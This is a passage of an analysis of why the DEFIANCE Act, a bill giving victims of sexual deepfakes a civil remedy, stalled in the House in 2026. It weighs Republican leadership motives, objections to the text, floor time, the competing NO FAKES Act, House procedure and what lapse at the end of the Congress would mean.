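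Republican leaders could have passed the bill while giving Ocasio-Cortez less of the credit. Durbin sponsored the Senate's version, and Lee could have managed the debate in the House. But reporters would still have called it Ocasio-Cortez's bill, as several headlines already did, so this does not refute the claim that Republican leaders want to deny her a success. That explanation for the delay is plausible and the best-sourced so far, but no Republican leader has confirmed it.

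### Objections, floor time and other bills

A quiet disagreement about the text could also hold up a bill. Semblen lists only one critic, Cynthia Lummis, for her objection in the Senate in June 2024. It found no member of Congress on record against the bill, but this is weak evidence of support because Semblen counts only members' own statements on the bill. By that standard, it classed 525 of 533 members as "not on record", including many who must be cosponsors.

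Lee said in January that "extensive work" had dealt with any First Amendment problem and that the bill would not affect Section 230. Ocasio-Cortez told the Washington Examiner that the sponsors had addressed the concerns raised about the 2024 bill. Asked about resistance from technology companies, she said they were "OK on that front." Neither said who had raised the concerns. Jordan's talks with Lee may have been about changes to the text, and he could have raised real questions, such as whether Congress can punish someone for making an image that nobody else sees. But he has not publicly asked for any change.

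Garcia's January article also noted that Musk had promised to support Republicans in the 2026 elections. A party that wanted his money might not want a vote that drew attention to Grok, but Garcia did not report that Musk or his companies had asked anyone to stop the bill.

Lack of time explains at most some of the delay. McCarthy and Hill (2026), in *Conservative rebellion keeps House floor frozen*, reported on 30 June that a few hard-line Republicans had begun blocking most business on the House floor the week before, including the annual defense bill, over unrelated grievances. The House has since gone back to work. The DEFIANCE Act would have needed one roll call, and the House held its 332nd of the year on 1 December, when it accepted the Senate's changes to another bill, the Survivor Justice Tax Prevention Act (Office of the Clerk, U.S. House of Representatives, *Roll Call 332*, 2026).

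Another deepfake bill, the NO FAKES Act, has been competing for attention in the Senate. It would give everyone an intellectual property right in their voice and likeness, so it would cover unauthorized songs and advertisements as well as sexual images. Platforms that made no good-faith effort to remove unauthorized deepfakes could owe up to $750,000 for each one. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that the committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June.

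The two bills have different supporters and opponents. TikTok and YouTube supported the NO FAKES Act, but NetChoice, a technology industry group, said it would push platforms to delete lawful posts. Mike Lee, a Utah Republican and cosponsor of the DEFIANCE Act, said the NO FAKES Act raised "potentially significant concerns regarding free speech". A House member could reasonably prefer the DEFIANCE Act over the same concerns.

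The NO FAKES Act could have delayed the DEFIANCE Act if House leaders wanted to deal with deepfakes in one large bill, but so far this is only a guess. In June, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was negotiating with the White House over a package that combined the NO FAKES Act with child safety rules and limits on state AI laws. Her spokesperson did not name the DEFIANCE Act as part of the package, and neither Johnson nor Jordan has said he was waiting for the package.

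### Why the same scandal had different results

The Senate sent the DEFIANCE Act to the House at the height of the Grok scandal. The Speaker said he supported it, and within nine days a celebrity and members of both parties were at the Capitol asking him for a vote. The outrage was not enough to get the bill through the House in January.

Inaction has different effects in the two chambers. Durbin was in the Senate minority, but he could bring up the bill himself, and it passed because no other senator objected. An opponent would have had to object publicly and take the blame. Axios (2024) reported that after Lummis objected in 2024, Chuck Schumer complained that "only one member" had blocked the bill.

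In the House, unlike in the Senate, leaders can block a bill by staying silent. Ocasio-Cortez cannot bring up the bill by herself, and a leader who doesn't want a vote never has to object or give a reason. He can even say he supports the bill. Members can force a vote with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, and the bill had fewer than 60 cosponsors in July. Many Republicans who would vote for the bill might refuse to sign because a petition openly challenges their leaders.

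The 2024 bill supports this explanation, because it stalled in the House in the same way before Grok became widely known for undressing people in images. The scandal may have made the Senate act sooner, but it has not changed the result in the House so far. The comparison doesn't show whether the House's procedures or its leaders' choices are responsible, because the procedures matter only when leaders decide not to schedule a vote.

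### What happens if Congress adjourns

If the House does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses. Supporters would then have to reintroduce it and get it through both chambers.

This happened to the earlier bill two years ago. The Senate passed that bill in July 2024, more than five months before the Congress ended, although Ocasio-Cortez told the Washington Examiner that it had passed "at the end of 2024", very close to the end of the term. She also said it had been making "real breakthroughs". In January 2026 she expected an earlier start to help, and the House has since had almost eleven months to vote.

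Starting again in the Senate would be harder than it was in 2025. Graham has died and Durbin did not run for reelection, so the bill would need a new lead sponsor from each party. One senator could again block quick passage.

The House would probably be easier. Democrats won it in November, with a majority NBC News estimated at 83 seats, according to Raw Story's *'Oh my God!' AOC astounded as GOP signals it's learned nothing* (2026). Republican leaders would no longer control the schedule, and a Democratic Speaker would have little reason to deny Ocasio-Cortez a success.

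A delay of several months would still matter to victims, because the bill would probably not cover sexual deepfakes that people make or share before it becomes law.
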